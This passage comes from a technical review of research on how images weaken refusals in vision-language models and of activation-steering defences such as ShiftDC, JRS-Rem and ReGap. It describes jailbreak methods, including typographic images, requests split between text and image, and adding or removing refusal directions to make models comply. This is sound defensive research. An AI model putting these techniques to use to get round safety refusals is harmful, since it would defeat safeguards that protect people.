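Zou and colleagues turned this analysis into a correction called Activation Shift Disentanglement and Calibration (ShiftDC). It uses the safety direction $s^{(l)}$, which they calculate once for each layer from harmful and harmless text inputs. For each request that includes an image, ShiftDC then follows four steps.

1. The VLM writes a caption for the image, with the user's request in view.

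2. It processes the request once with the image and once with the caption. Subtracting the second state from the first gives the shift $m^{(l)}$.

3. Projecting the shift onto the safety direction gives the part that ShiftDC will remove:

$$\text{proj}_{s}(m^{(l)}) = \frac{m^{(l)} \cdot s^{(l)}}{\|s^{(l)}\|^2}\, s^{(l)}$$

4. ShiftDC subtracts this part from the state with the image, and the model generates its answer from the result:

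$$\hat{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(x, \text{img}) - \text{proj}_{s}(m^{(l)})$$

Unlike CMRM, ShiftDC changes the state along only one direction, which should preserve most of the information the model took from the image.

The formula has a consequence that matters for interpreting the results. Multiplying both sides by $s^{(l)}$ gives

$$s^{(l)} \cdot \hat{h}^{(l)} = s^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l)}(x, c)$$

The corrected state therefore has the same position along the safety direction as the captioned request. In effect, ShiftDC takes its estimate of harm from the caption and everything else from the image. It would work just as well if the model had failed to recognise the harm in the picture but named it in the caption, so a lower attack success rate with ShiftDC cannot show whether that happened.

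After the correction, a new t-SNE plot showed harmful and harmless image inputs as separate groups, with most of the harmful ones on the correct side of the text boundary. This check is weaker than it looks, because ShiftDC copies the position along the safety direction from text inputs that were already separable, so separation was expected.

The choice of layers also matters. Zou and colleagues corrected every layer from a chosen starting point to layer 32, and the attack success rate was lowest when they started in the middle of the model. Starting at layer 1 gave the worst result, and correcting only the last ten layers also worked poorly. They suggest that early layers do not yet represent harmfulness along a clear direction. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that editing all layers worked best for CMRM on LLaVA-1.5-7B, though CMRM does not depend on finding a safety direction in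 each layer.

The accompanying code, which the GitHub user Renovamen published under the paper's title, corrects layers 10 to 31 in its example for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It calculates the corrections from states stored during separate runs with the image and with the caption. Those runs appear to be uncorrected. If they are, the edits can accumulate as CMRM's do, and the final state may lie further towards the harmful side than the captioned request's state.

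### Safety results

Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five open VLMs. The attack success rate on typographic images across all 13 MM-SafetyBench categories ranged from 60.5% to 74.4% without a defence and from 32.1% to 45.4% with ShiftDC.

Results differ greatly between the categories in those averages. LLaVA-1.5-7B rarely refuses even plain-text requests in five of them: political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. On combined images, ShiftDC left its rate above 92% in all five. This would be expected if ShiftDC recovers refusals that the model already gives to text, and it is evidence against ShiftDC simply making the model refuse everything.

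The other eight categories, which cover clear harm, give a better picture of its effect. Averaging them for LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the following attack success rates, in per cent:

| Image | No defence | ShiftDC | ECSO | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 17.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
| Typographic | 52.7 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Combined | 53.3 | 10.3 | 18.8 | 13.1 |

AdaShield adds a prompt that tells the model to check the image and the request for harm. ECSO replaces the image with a caption. The full version does this only when the model judges its first answer unsafe, but Zou and colleagues left out that check. ECSO is the most informative comparison because it answers from much the same captioned text that ShiftDC uses to estimate harm. ShiftDC did better than ECSO on all three types of image, so either the image information left after its correction helped or the correction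 went beyond the captioned state.

On text-only questions about the same topics, the average was 22.5%, so generated pictures without words produced a lower rate than plain text. Over all 13 categories, the rate was also lower with these pictures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, although the paper describes them as causing a slight increase. The large increases came from images with harmful words written on them. If the presence of an image were enough to make harmful requests look safe, the generated pictures should have weakened refusals too. However, the text-only questions are worded differently from those paired with images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the image's effect.

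(For Qwen-VL-7B, the fifth model, the text-only figures match LLaVA's in all 13 categories. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it leaves no usable text baseline for that model.)

Results were similar on FigStep, a benchmark of 520 images that contain typed harmful instructions. ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 28.7% to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V-7B. The rates with ECSO were nearly as low, at 9.7% and 10.9%.

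For all these rates, Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any word or phrase from a list of keywords. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "harmful", "However" and "In fact". *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* treats some of the same words as warnings within harmful answers, and gives an example in which a model provides step-by-step instructions for hacking a device and then adds that hacking is illegal. The keyword rule would count that answer as a refusal. ShiftDC could therefore lower the measured rate by making the model add more warnings, without making it withhold the instructions. When the same paper retested ShiftDC on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a stricter judging procedure, many more attacks still succeeded.

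### Utility and cost

ShiftDC preserved the models' ability to answer ordinary image questions much better than ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 without a defence, 30.4 with ShiftDC and 25.4 with ECSO. On the perception part of MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 1507.4 both with and without ShiftDC. Of the four models tested, Qwen-VL-7B lost the most on MM-Vet with ShiftDC, dropping from 40.9 to 39.7.

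Zou and colleagues also checked for false alarms by asking each model whether harmless requests were harmful. The share of wrong answers rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But the requests came from MME, MM-Vet and LLaVA's training data, which contain ordinary questions rather than harmless ones that sound dangerous. The test also measured the models' explicit judgements of harm, and a model can refuse a request it would label harmless.

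AdaShield's defensive prompt moved hidden states away from the harmless side in most layers, for harmful and harmless inputs alike, which may be why such prompts lead to unnecessary refusals. ShiftDC instead uses the captioned version of each request as a reference, so a harmless image with a harmless caption should need little correction.

Getting that reference point requires an extra caption for every image, which adds time. The average time per answer for LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds on MM-SafetyBench, or about 76%, and from 0.40 to 0.65 seconds on MME. ECSO was a little slower, at 0.65 seconds on MM-SafetyBench and 0.67 on MME. The relative increase would be smaller for long answers, since the model writes the caption only once.

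### VLM-Guard and harm stated in the text

*VLM-GUARD* (2025) also argues that images weaken refusals by blurring the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and names the modality gap as the cause. Its plot of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states shows harmful and harmless questions largely apart in plain text and much closer together when a blank image is added. This evidence complements the probes because the harm is explicit in the text, and the blank image contains no harm for the model to miss. However, the plot shows only two dimensions. The harmful and harmless states may still be easy to separate in others, which the paper does not test with a probe.

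The method, VLM-Guard, takes its safety directions from the differences between 64 harmful and 64 harmless text questions. It finds the main directions $V$ among these differences and changes the hidden state as follows:

$$h^{*} = h + \alpha\, g\, h V^{\top} V$$

The term $hV^{\top}V$ is the part of the state that lies along the safety directions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The gate $g$ is 1 when the state has a positive component along the first direction, which VLM-Guard treats as a sign of harmful intent, and 0 otherwise. The method therefore strengthens the signal of harm only when that component is positive.

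The paper also describes removing the same part of the state to reduce the image's influence. This is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which adds to that part. Removing it would also be risky, since Arditi and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by removing a similar direction.

The VLM-Guard paper tested its method on 100 harmful instructions, using a language model as the judge. Adding a blank image raised LLaVA's attack success rate from 15% to 34%, and VLM-Guard reduced it to 6%. On 100 requests whose harm depended on both text and image, VLM-Guard reduced the rate from 72% to 6%. But it also reduced the rate for text-only instructions from 15% to 4%, and for text-only jailbreak prompts from 42% to 6%. Those inputs had no image-induced shift to correct, so much of the improvement probably comes from making the model more likely to refuse in general.

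The gate also complicates the claim that images hide harm from the model. VLM-Guard cut the rate at which LLaVA answered harmful requests paired with a blank image from 34% to 6%, so the gate must have opened for most of the requests LLaVA had been answering. It may have opened because those requests still looked harmful along the first safety direction, in which case the blank image had not hidden the harm. Or it may have opened for nearly all requests, in which case VLM-Guard would push harmless ones towards refusal too. The paper reports how fluent the model's answers are but not how often it refuses harmless requests, so either is possible.

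## Harm that is recognised but not refused

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that images weaken refusal without hiding the harm in a request. On their account, the image moves the hidden state into a region where the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

Wei and colleagues used explicit harm, leaving the harmful request in words and adding images to it. They avoided implicit-harm data because it changes the wording of a request and relies on pictures the model may not understand.

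### Explicit requests with images

Wei and colleagues took their harmful inputs from two benchmarks. *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, HADES, which has 750 written requests about violence, self-harm, animal abuse, financial crime and privacy violations. Each request contains one harmful word or phrase that a picture could show. The second was MM-SafetyBench, this time with its explicit questions. Wei and colleagues paired every request with a generated picture, a typographic image and a combination of the two, which gave 7,290 harmful inputs. They also took 3,000 ordinary image questions from LLaVA's training data.

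They ran these inputs through LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B, recorded the last input token's hidden state at each layer, and sorted the harmful inputs by whether the model refused or answered.

Harmless inputs, refused harmful inputs and answered harmful inputs formed three separate groups in PCA plots. In the full space, the answered harmful inputs also lay close to their own average, while the other two groups lay further from it. Linear probes trained to tell the three groups apart had nearly perfect F1 scores in the middle and deep layers. (F1 combines the share of a probe's labels that are right with the share of the group it finds.) Wei and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm even when it answers.

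The probes may have detected particular words in the hidden states rather than a judgement that the request is dangerous. The harmless and harmful inputs come from different datasets, and only the harmful ones contain words like "bomb". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious inputs learn trigger words and instruction patterns, and that simple methods based on short word sequences perform about as well.

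Refused and answered inputs are relatively easy to separate in the deepest layers, where the last token's state largely reflects how the answer will begin. Separating them in the middle layers is more informative, because the model has more processing left to do.

Even a reliable probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in safety-trained VLMs that detected harm almost perfectly, but removing them either left refusal intact or made the answers incoherent.

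### Warnings inside harmful answers

The third piece of evidence is that many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers contained safety warnings, such as a reminder that hacking is illegal. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers with a warning. RedTeam2K is another set of 2,000 explicit requests.

| Dataset | Explicit harm | Implicit harm |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 70.24 | 49.55 |
| HADES | 76.18 | 68.52 |
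| RedTeam2K | 69.69 | not tested |

Wei and colleagues counted an answer as containing a warning if it matched any phrase on a list. Some entries, such as "illegal" and "unethical", are good signs of a warning, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is essential to", are common in any set of instructions. In the paper's example of a hacking answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice to cover one's tracks. That answer also ends with a real warning, but the example shows how the rule could count answers that have none. Wei and colleagues do not report how often the same phrases appear in answers to harmless questions, which would show how much this matters.

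A warning at the end of a harmful answer is weak evidence about the model's state at the last input token, where the failure supposedly occurs. By the time it gives the warning, the model can draw on everything it has written, including the steps for hacking a device. A closing reminder that hacking is illegal may therefore reflect harm that the model recognised in its own answer, after it had already failed to refuse.

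Research on language models, however, makes it plausible that a model can recognise harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that, at the end of the user's instruction, hidden states cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the whole input they cluster by whether the model refuses. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction without removing the harmfulness direction. In a *SafeDepth* (2026) experiment, the hidden states for 62 of 200 harmful prompts already indicated danger at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer.

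### The jailbreak direction

To measure how far an image moves a request towards being answered, Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak direction. It is the average state of the answered harmful inputs minus the average state of the refused ones, scaled to length 1:

$$d^{(l)} = \frac{\mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}}{\|\mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered}} - \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}\|}$$

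This is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Both groups consist of harmful requests, so this direction should depend less on harmfulness than the safety direction in ShiftDC does, although a model may refuse the most harmful requests more often.

The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image-induced shift that lies along this direction:

$$j^{(l)}(x) = d^{(l)} \cdot \big[h^{(l)}(x, \text{img}) - h^{(l)}(x)\big]$$

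Dividing $j$ by the length of the whole image-induced shift gives the cosine similarity between that shift and the jailbreak direction. Wei and colleagues use this similarity for most comparisons. In the middle and deep layers, the similarity was consistently larger for harmful requests that the models answered than for those they refused. It was close to zero for harmless requests. The pattern held for explicit harm, implicit harm and images built to defeat refusals.

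Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If a model refuses a request in plain text but answers it when an image is added, its state must move from the refusing side to the answering side, so $j$ will be large whatever caused the change. The answered group also includes requests that the model would have answered without an image. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered about a quarter of the HADES requests in plain text. A cleaner test would use only requests where adding the image changed the outcome.

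### How the shift grows with the picture's content

Two experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B link the jailbreak-related shift to the picture itself. In the first, the noise test, jailbreaks succeeded more often when more of the harmful picture was visible, and the shift rose with the success rate.

The second experiment tested the effect of how closely the image matched the text. HADES has five generated pictures for each request. Wei and colleagues ranked these by their CLIP similarity to the request and compared the ranks. Every rank contained the same requests, so differences in wording could not affect the result. Closer matches produced a larger shift and more harmful answers. But a picture that closely matches a request about weapons probably also shows more of the weapon, so the two experiments may have measured much the same thing. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that a harmful scene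 unrelated to the request makes a model less willing to comply. If so, harmful content would weaken refusal only when it was relevant to the request.

Wei and colleagues report that a blank image raises the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES by 28.13%, which appears to mean percentage points. Li and colleagues measured almost the same increase, from 26.13% with plain text to 54.13% with a blank image. Harmful photographs raised the rate further, to 68.13%, so about two thirds of the total increase occurred with a blank image and the rest depended on the image's content. The blank image accounted for a smaller share of the increase for MiniGPT-4, raising the rate from 2.80% to 8.80%, while harmful photographs raised it to 23.47%.

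Both the presence of an image and its content therefore seem to matter, and the noise experiment suggests that content acts along the jailbreak direction. The modality gap explains the effect of content less easily. A clear picture of a weapon and a noisy one both reach the backbone as image tokens, so a general separation between images and text does not obviously explain why the clear one weakens refusal more. A written description of the weapon might produce the same additional shift. Wei and colleagues compared image inputs with the request alone, without a caption, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of the extra information.

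### JRS-Rem

Their correction, JRS-Rem, removes the jailbreak-related shift while the model runs. They calculate one direction per layer from 50 answered and 50 refused HADES inputs. For each new request with an image, JRS-Rem compares the states with and without the image. If the normalised shift at a layer exceeds 0.2, it subtracts the part along the jailbreak direction:

$$\hat{h}^{(l)} = h^{(l)}(x, \text{img}) - j^{(l)}(x)\, d^{(l)}$$

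It does this only while the model generates the first token of its answer. The comparison doesn't need a caption. It takes two extra forward passes, which add relatively little compute when the answer is long.

The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after the correction for explicit requests with combined images. Wei and colleagues judged the answers by the majority verdict of a list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4.

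| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9 → 12.4 | 81.4 → 11.7 | 49.8 → 21.9 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7 → 2.1 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 39.2 → 9.1 |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7 → 6.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 | 43.6 → 9.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9 → 2.8 | 20.6 → 3.7 | 20.5 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 4.3 | 13.8 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.4 → 0.9 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 7.0 → 3.1 |

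The defence had much less to correct in the Qwen models. It also remained effective against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked and designed images to avoid triggering it. In a test on 100 HADES requests, such attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 12% for an attack designed without that knowledge.

Usefulness hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 32.1 to 31.6 on MM-Vet and kept the same scores on ScienceQA and MME. Qwen3-VL-8B lost the most on ScienceQA, dropping from 86.8 to 85.3. But more than half of the ScienceQA test questions have no image, so they have no image-induced shift to remove. As in the tests of CMRM and ShiftDC, none of the benchmarks focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

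At each corrected layer, JRS-Rem moves the request back to its text-only position between refusal and answering, much as ShiftDC moves it back to the captioned position along the safety direction. For explicit harm, this should restore the refusals that the model gives in plain text. The attack success rate can also fall below the text-only rate, because JRS-Rem never reverses a shift towards refusal. If an image makes the model refuse a request it would have answered in plain text, the model still refuses after the correction.

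JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 67.0% to 35.3% on the implicit version of HADES and from 67.2% to 19.1% on implicit MM-SafetyBench. These drops are unexpected, since restoring the text-only position should help much less when the text alone is harmless. Perhaps a question about "this product" with no picture makes the model likely to say that it cannot help, which could look like a refusal. Corrections could also accumulate across layers, as they may in CMRM. In either case, JRS-Rem would do more than restore a judgement that the image had disturbed.

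### Testing the direction on new data

A direction calculated from answered and refused inputs will separate those same inputs even if it means nothing. Suppose the labels were random and the states varied equally in all $D$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ inputs in each group, the distance between the two averages would be about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so with 50 inputs per group the averages would lie almost 13 standard deviations apart by chance. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces this problem, but only new data can rule it out.

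Wei and colleagues ran several such tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They estimated directions from MM-SafetyBench and RedTeam2K as well as HADES, used each in JRS-Rem, and left the estimation samples out of the evaluation. The attack success rates differed from those with the original direction by at most 1.7 percentage points. Directions also transferred between types of harm. One estimated only from requests about animal abuse reduced the attack success rate on requests about violence from 92.0% to 14.7%.

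They also measured the direction's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen answered input lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen refused one. Chance would be 0.5. In the middle and deep layers, the AUROC was above 0.85 on all three explicit datasets and both implicit ones.

The transfer results resolve the concern about overfitting, but they do not show that the direction causes anything, since a direction that only predicted refusals would also transfer. To test causation, Wei and colleagues changed the hidden states while keeping the text, image and weights fixed. Removing half of the jailbreak-related shift lowered the attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. Removing a component of the same size along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. In the opposite test, they added a shift typical of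 answered harmful requests to ones the model had refused. The model then answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction.

This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and CMRM's evaluation had no comparable baseline. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because in thousands of dimensions it will almost always be nearly perpendicular to any direction that affects refusal. A refusal direction taken from text-only inputs would be a stronger one. If it worked equally well, the experiment would have found a direction that controls refusal in general, and images would be one of the things that shift the model's activations along it.

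### The version of the hypothesis in dispute

The findings are evidence against the idea that an image makes an explicitly harmful request indistinguishable from a harmless one. They are compatible with the broader modality-gap hypothesis, which requires only that the image move the model's internal state away from where the backbone learned to refuse. The interventions support that part of the hypothesis by showing that a shift along one direction can determine whether LLaVA-1.5-7B refuses. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the shift arises because image tokens lie far from text tokens.

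The probe results from Zou and colleagues and from Wei and colleagues conflict less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Zou and colleagues trained a probe on text and found that it often labelled harmful image inputs as safe. Wei and colleagues trained theirs on image inputs, so it could learn where the harmful ones lay in the hidden state. The backbone learned to refuse from text, so it is more like the text-trained probe. The hidden state could still contain information about harm that a probe trained on images can detect, but in a position that does not trigger the backbone's refusal mechanism. Testing a text-trained probe on explicit requests with images would help to settle whether this is the case.

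Results from newer models fit the view that an image can change how a model treats a request it has understood. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. Five of them refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests whatever the image. However, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases that switched from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image, at 88% to 99% compared with 85.6% for plain text.

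Models may still fail to recognise harm that arises only from combining an image with text. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together. The models identified the content of each but failed to connect the two into the harmful meaning. A correction that restores refusal after a model has recognised harm would not fix this failure.

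## Removing only the drift that lies outside the refusal direction

ShiftDC and JRS-Rem both remove the part of the image-induced shift that lies along a direction linked to harm or refusal. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead left that part in place and removed the rest. If refusal still recovers, a direct push away from refusal can't fully explain why refusals are weaker on image inputs.

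They tested three open omni-modal models, which accept audio as well as images and text: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct (Qwen3-Omni for short).

### How developers trained the three models

The modality-gap hypothesis assumes that the backbone learned to refuse from text before it was trained on images. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a text model, and added vision and audio encoders. They kept the language model fixed while they trained small adapters, which act as a projector, and then the encoders. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes starting similarly from Qwen3 and combining single-modality and mixed data from early in pretraining. In *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their model on Qwen3-8B and connected its parts so that they could train them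 all together. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) also describes starting from an existing language model.

All three models therefore learned text first, but they may not have learned to refuse before they were trained on images and audio. Developers usually teach refusal during post-training, which for an omni-modal model can come after the backbone has processed large amounts of image and audio data. In that case, the backbone would not have had a finished refusal mechanism when it first received these unfamiliar inputs, contrary to the hypothesis. Its refusals might instead be weaker on images because of which kinds of input the safety examples covered. Guo and colleagues did not test when the models learned to refuse.

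### Building the two axes

Guo and colleagues computed the refusal direction from text alone. They ran each model on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful written instructions, and sorted the last-token hidden states by whether the model refused or answered. They then subtracted the average answered state from the average refused state to get the refusal direction $r^{(l)}$ at layer $l$. They don't report how many instructions fell into each group, and the answered group may have been small. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of AdvBench requests in plain text. A model with that refusal rate would leave at most about 50 answered requests to average, which would make the direction noisy.

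For the other axis, Guo and colleagues needed the same request in several formats. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, had turned 972 harmful requests into 24 formats each, using text, speech, generated pictures, written words in images, video and combinations of these. Guo and colleagues took 472 of the requests and averaged the displacement from the text version $x_t$ to the versions with other modalities $x_o$:

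$$g^{(l)}_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(x_t,\,x_o)\in\mathcal{P}} \big[h^{(l)}(x_o) - h^{(l)}(x_t)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs. They then removed whatever part of this average lay along the refusal direction:

$$g^{(l)} = g^{(l)}_{\text{raw}} - \frac{g^{(l)}_{\text{raw}} \cdot r^{(l)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|^2}\, r^{(l)}$$

The result is the drift direction, which is at right angles to the refusal direction. In a two-dimensional example where the horizontal axis measures refusal, suppose switching away from plain text moves a state by $(-3, 4)$. The state has lost 3 units of refusal and moved 4 units vertically. JRS-Rem would restore the 3 units. The drift direction is $(0, 4)$, so Guo and colleagues would remove the 4 units and leave the loss of refusal in place.

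Every input now has a position on each axis, $\phi_r = h \cdot r$ for refusal and $\phi_g = h \cdot g$ for drift. This assumes that a refusal direction learned from text still applies to images and audio. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) makes the same assumption. Guo and colleagues estimated a separate refusal direction for each input format and found that the directions were very similar, particularly at the final layer, which supports the assumption. However, some similarity is expected at that layer because refusals tend to begin in the same way.

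### Refused and answered requests overlap as drift grows

For text inputs, harmful requests that a model refuses lie further along the refusal direction than those it answers. Guo and colleagues tested whether this separation holds at different amounts of drift. Their measure, conditional refusal separability (CRS), uses only the harmful inputs within a narrow range of $\phi_g$ and calculates how well the refusal coordinate separates refused inputs from answered ones.

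The calculation is a silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are. For input $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to other members of its own group and $b_i$ the average distance to members of the other group. CRS is the average over the $n$ inputs in the range:

$$\text{CRS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

CRS approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and is close to 0 when they overlap. In all three models, CRS fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. Guo and colleagues call this safety geometry collapse.

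The trend mainly compares formats. In the plot for MiniCPM-o-4.5, inputs of the same format had a similar range of drift, largely regardless of whether the model refused or answered them, and image-only inputs had drifted furthest. Images may differ from speech in other ways that affect refusal, such as the number of safety examples developers included for each, and any of these differences would produce the same curve. Showing that drift predicts compliance among inputs of one format would be more convincing.

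CRS and attack success are also not independent, because both depend on which inputs the model answered. A change in the mix of refused and answered inputs can by itself change the silhouette average.

Results from Wang and colleagues make it harder to blame weaker refusals on the image format alone. When they rendered AdvBench requests in full as black text on a white image, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still refused more than 90% of them. Its refusal rate dropped to about 75% when they divided each request between text and image, for example by asking how to make "the thing in the image" and showing only the word "bomb". The model had to combine the two inputs before it could recognise the harm in these divided requests.

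Wang and colleagues also measured the vector from harmless to harmful inputs within each format. Its length was 95% of the text version's for requests in images alone, and 45% to 72% for requests divided between modalities. A shorter vector means harmful and harmless inputs lie closer together, which resembles the collapse Guo and colleagues describe. But in this model the shortening came from dividing the request, since the vector hardly shortened when an image contained the whole request.

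### Subtracting drift without adding refusal

To test whether drift weakens refusal, Guo and colleagues subtracted it from the hidden states while the model processed the input:

$$h'^{(l)} = h^{(l)} - \lambda\, g^{(l)}$$

The strength $\lambda$ is the same for every input and every layer. Because the two directions are at right angles, the subtraction leaves the refusal coordinate unchanged at the layer where it happens:

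$$r^{(l)} \cdot h'^{(l)} = r^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l)} - \lambda\, r^{(l)} \cdot g^{(l)} = r^{(l)} \cdot h^{(l)}$$

Attack success still generally fell as $\lambda$ increased. On Qwen3-Omni, refused and answered inputs also became easier to separate. Small values of $\lambda$ sometimes improved performance on ordinary questions, but large values made it worse, presumably because the drift direction also carries information the model needs about images and sound.

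Even a small $\lambda$ may produce a large total correction, because the edits can add up across layers, as they may in CMRM. If the drift vectors at ten successive layers were identical and the model did not compensate for the edits, a strength of 0.1 at each layer would remove the entire average drift.

If the subtraction adds no refusal at its own layer, any increase has to appear later. Guo and colleagues measured this with a score that compares the refusal coordinate at layer $l$ after subtracting drift at earlier layers, $\tilde{h}^{(l)}$, with the original coordinate:

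$$S^{(l)}(x) = \frac{\big[\tilde{h}^{(l)}(x) - h^{(l)}(x)\big] \cdot r^{(l)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|}$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the score rose in the middle and late layers. It rose much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones, and most for harmful inputs that the model had originally answered. Guo and colleagues call this self-rectification. They interpret it as the model regaining its own ability to recognise and refuse harm once the drift is smaller.

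Part of the score could have a simpler origin. The change in the state at layer $l$ has two components:

$$\tilde{h}^{(l)}(x) - h^{(l)}(x) = -\lambda \sum_{k<l} g^{(k)} + \Delta u^{(l)}(x)$$

The sum contains the subtracted drift vectors, carried forward from earlier layers, and $\Delta u^{(l)}(x)$ is the resulting change in what the layers compute. Each drift vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction at its own layer, but not necessarily to those at later layers. The carried-forward vectors can therefore raise or lower the refusal score even if the layers' computations don't change.

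However, this contribution is the same for every input, so it cannot by itself explain why harmful inputs respond more than harmless ones. That difference is the best evidence for self-rectification, but it doesn't require the model to regain an understanding of harm. A uniform push could affect harmful inputs more if they were already closer to the point where the model refuses.

A related experiment found a similar selective response in models that take only images and text. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) took a model's average state on harmful text requests it refused and subtracted its average state on risky image-text requests it answered. Adding the resulting vector to Qwen3-VL-8B at layer 16, just before the layers most closely tied to refusal, increased the model's tendency to refuse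 risky image inputs much more than harmless ones. In Gemma-3-12B, the effect appeared at layer 15. A change in earlier layers can therefore cause selective refusal in later ones. But the vector reflected the explicit harm in the text requests as well as any difference in modality, and Xiao and colleagues did not remove its refusal component, so their result supports the mechanism but does not show that drift is responsible.

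### The ReGap (drift correction) algorithm

A fixed strength large enough to restore refusal can damage ordinary answers. ReGap (drift correction) therefore uses the self-rectification score to choose a strength for each input:

1. Process the input normally up to a chosen layer $l_s$ and record the last token's hidden state.

2. Process it again up to that layer, subtracting drift at strength 0.1, and calculate the score $S^{(l_s)}(x)$.

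3. Compare the score with a threshold $\tau$. Choose the stronger correction $\lambda_1$ if the score is higher and the weaker correction $\lambda_2$ if it isn't.

4. Process the whole input with the chosen correction at every layer, then generate the answer without further changes.

The layer, threshold and strengths differ by model and by type of input. For images, the two strengths are 0.30 and 0.15 on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and 0.10 and 0 on the other two models. Guo and colleagues fitted the thresholds to harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench and harmless ones from OmniInstruct, an instruction dataset, after converting the harmless ones to the same formats.

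The threshold separated harmful from harmless inputs with an accuracy of 92% to 100%. Since the two kinds of request come from different datasets, the threshold may partly separate them by topic or wording, as the probes in earlier studies may have done. Guo and colleagues do not report how it classifies harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The fitted thresholds also complicate the idea of self-rectification. All nine are negative, ranging from −0.14 to −8.01, and at least 97% of harmless inputs scored below them, so the small test correction must have moved almost all harmless inputs away from refusal. The carried-forward drift vectors might account for the negative scores. The algorithm requires only that harmful and harmless inputs score differently, so a harmful input could pass the threshold even if the correction moved it away from refusal, provided that it moved less than the harmless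 inputs did.

The correction strengths published for audio combined with text on MiniCPM-o-4.5 are probably wrong. The stronger correction is listed as 0 and the weaker one as −0.10, which would add drift. With those values, ReGap (drift correction) would leave nearly all harmful inputs unchanged, yet the reported attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%.

### Results on harmful and ordinary inputs

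The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, before and after ReGap (drift correction). The image column is an average over the image formats in Omni-SafetyBench. AudioJailBench contains spoken jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Omni-SafetyBench images | MM-SafetyBench | AudioJailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 → 17.1 | 76.8 → 14.2 | 49.6 → 17.0 |
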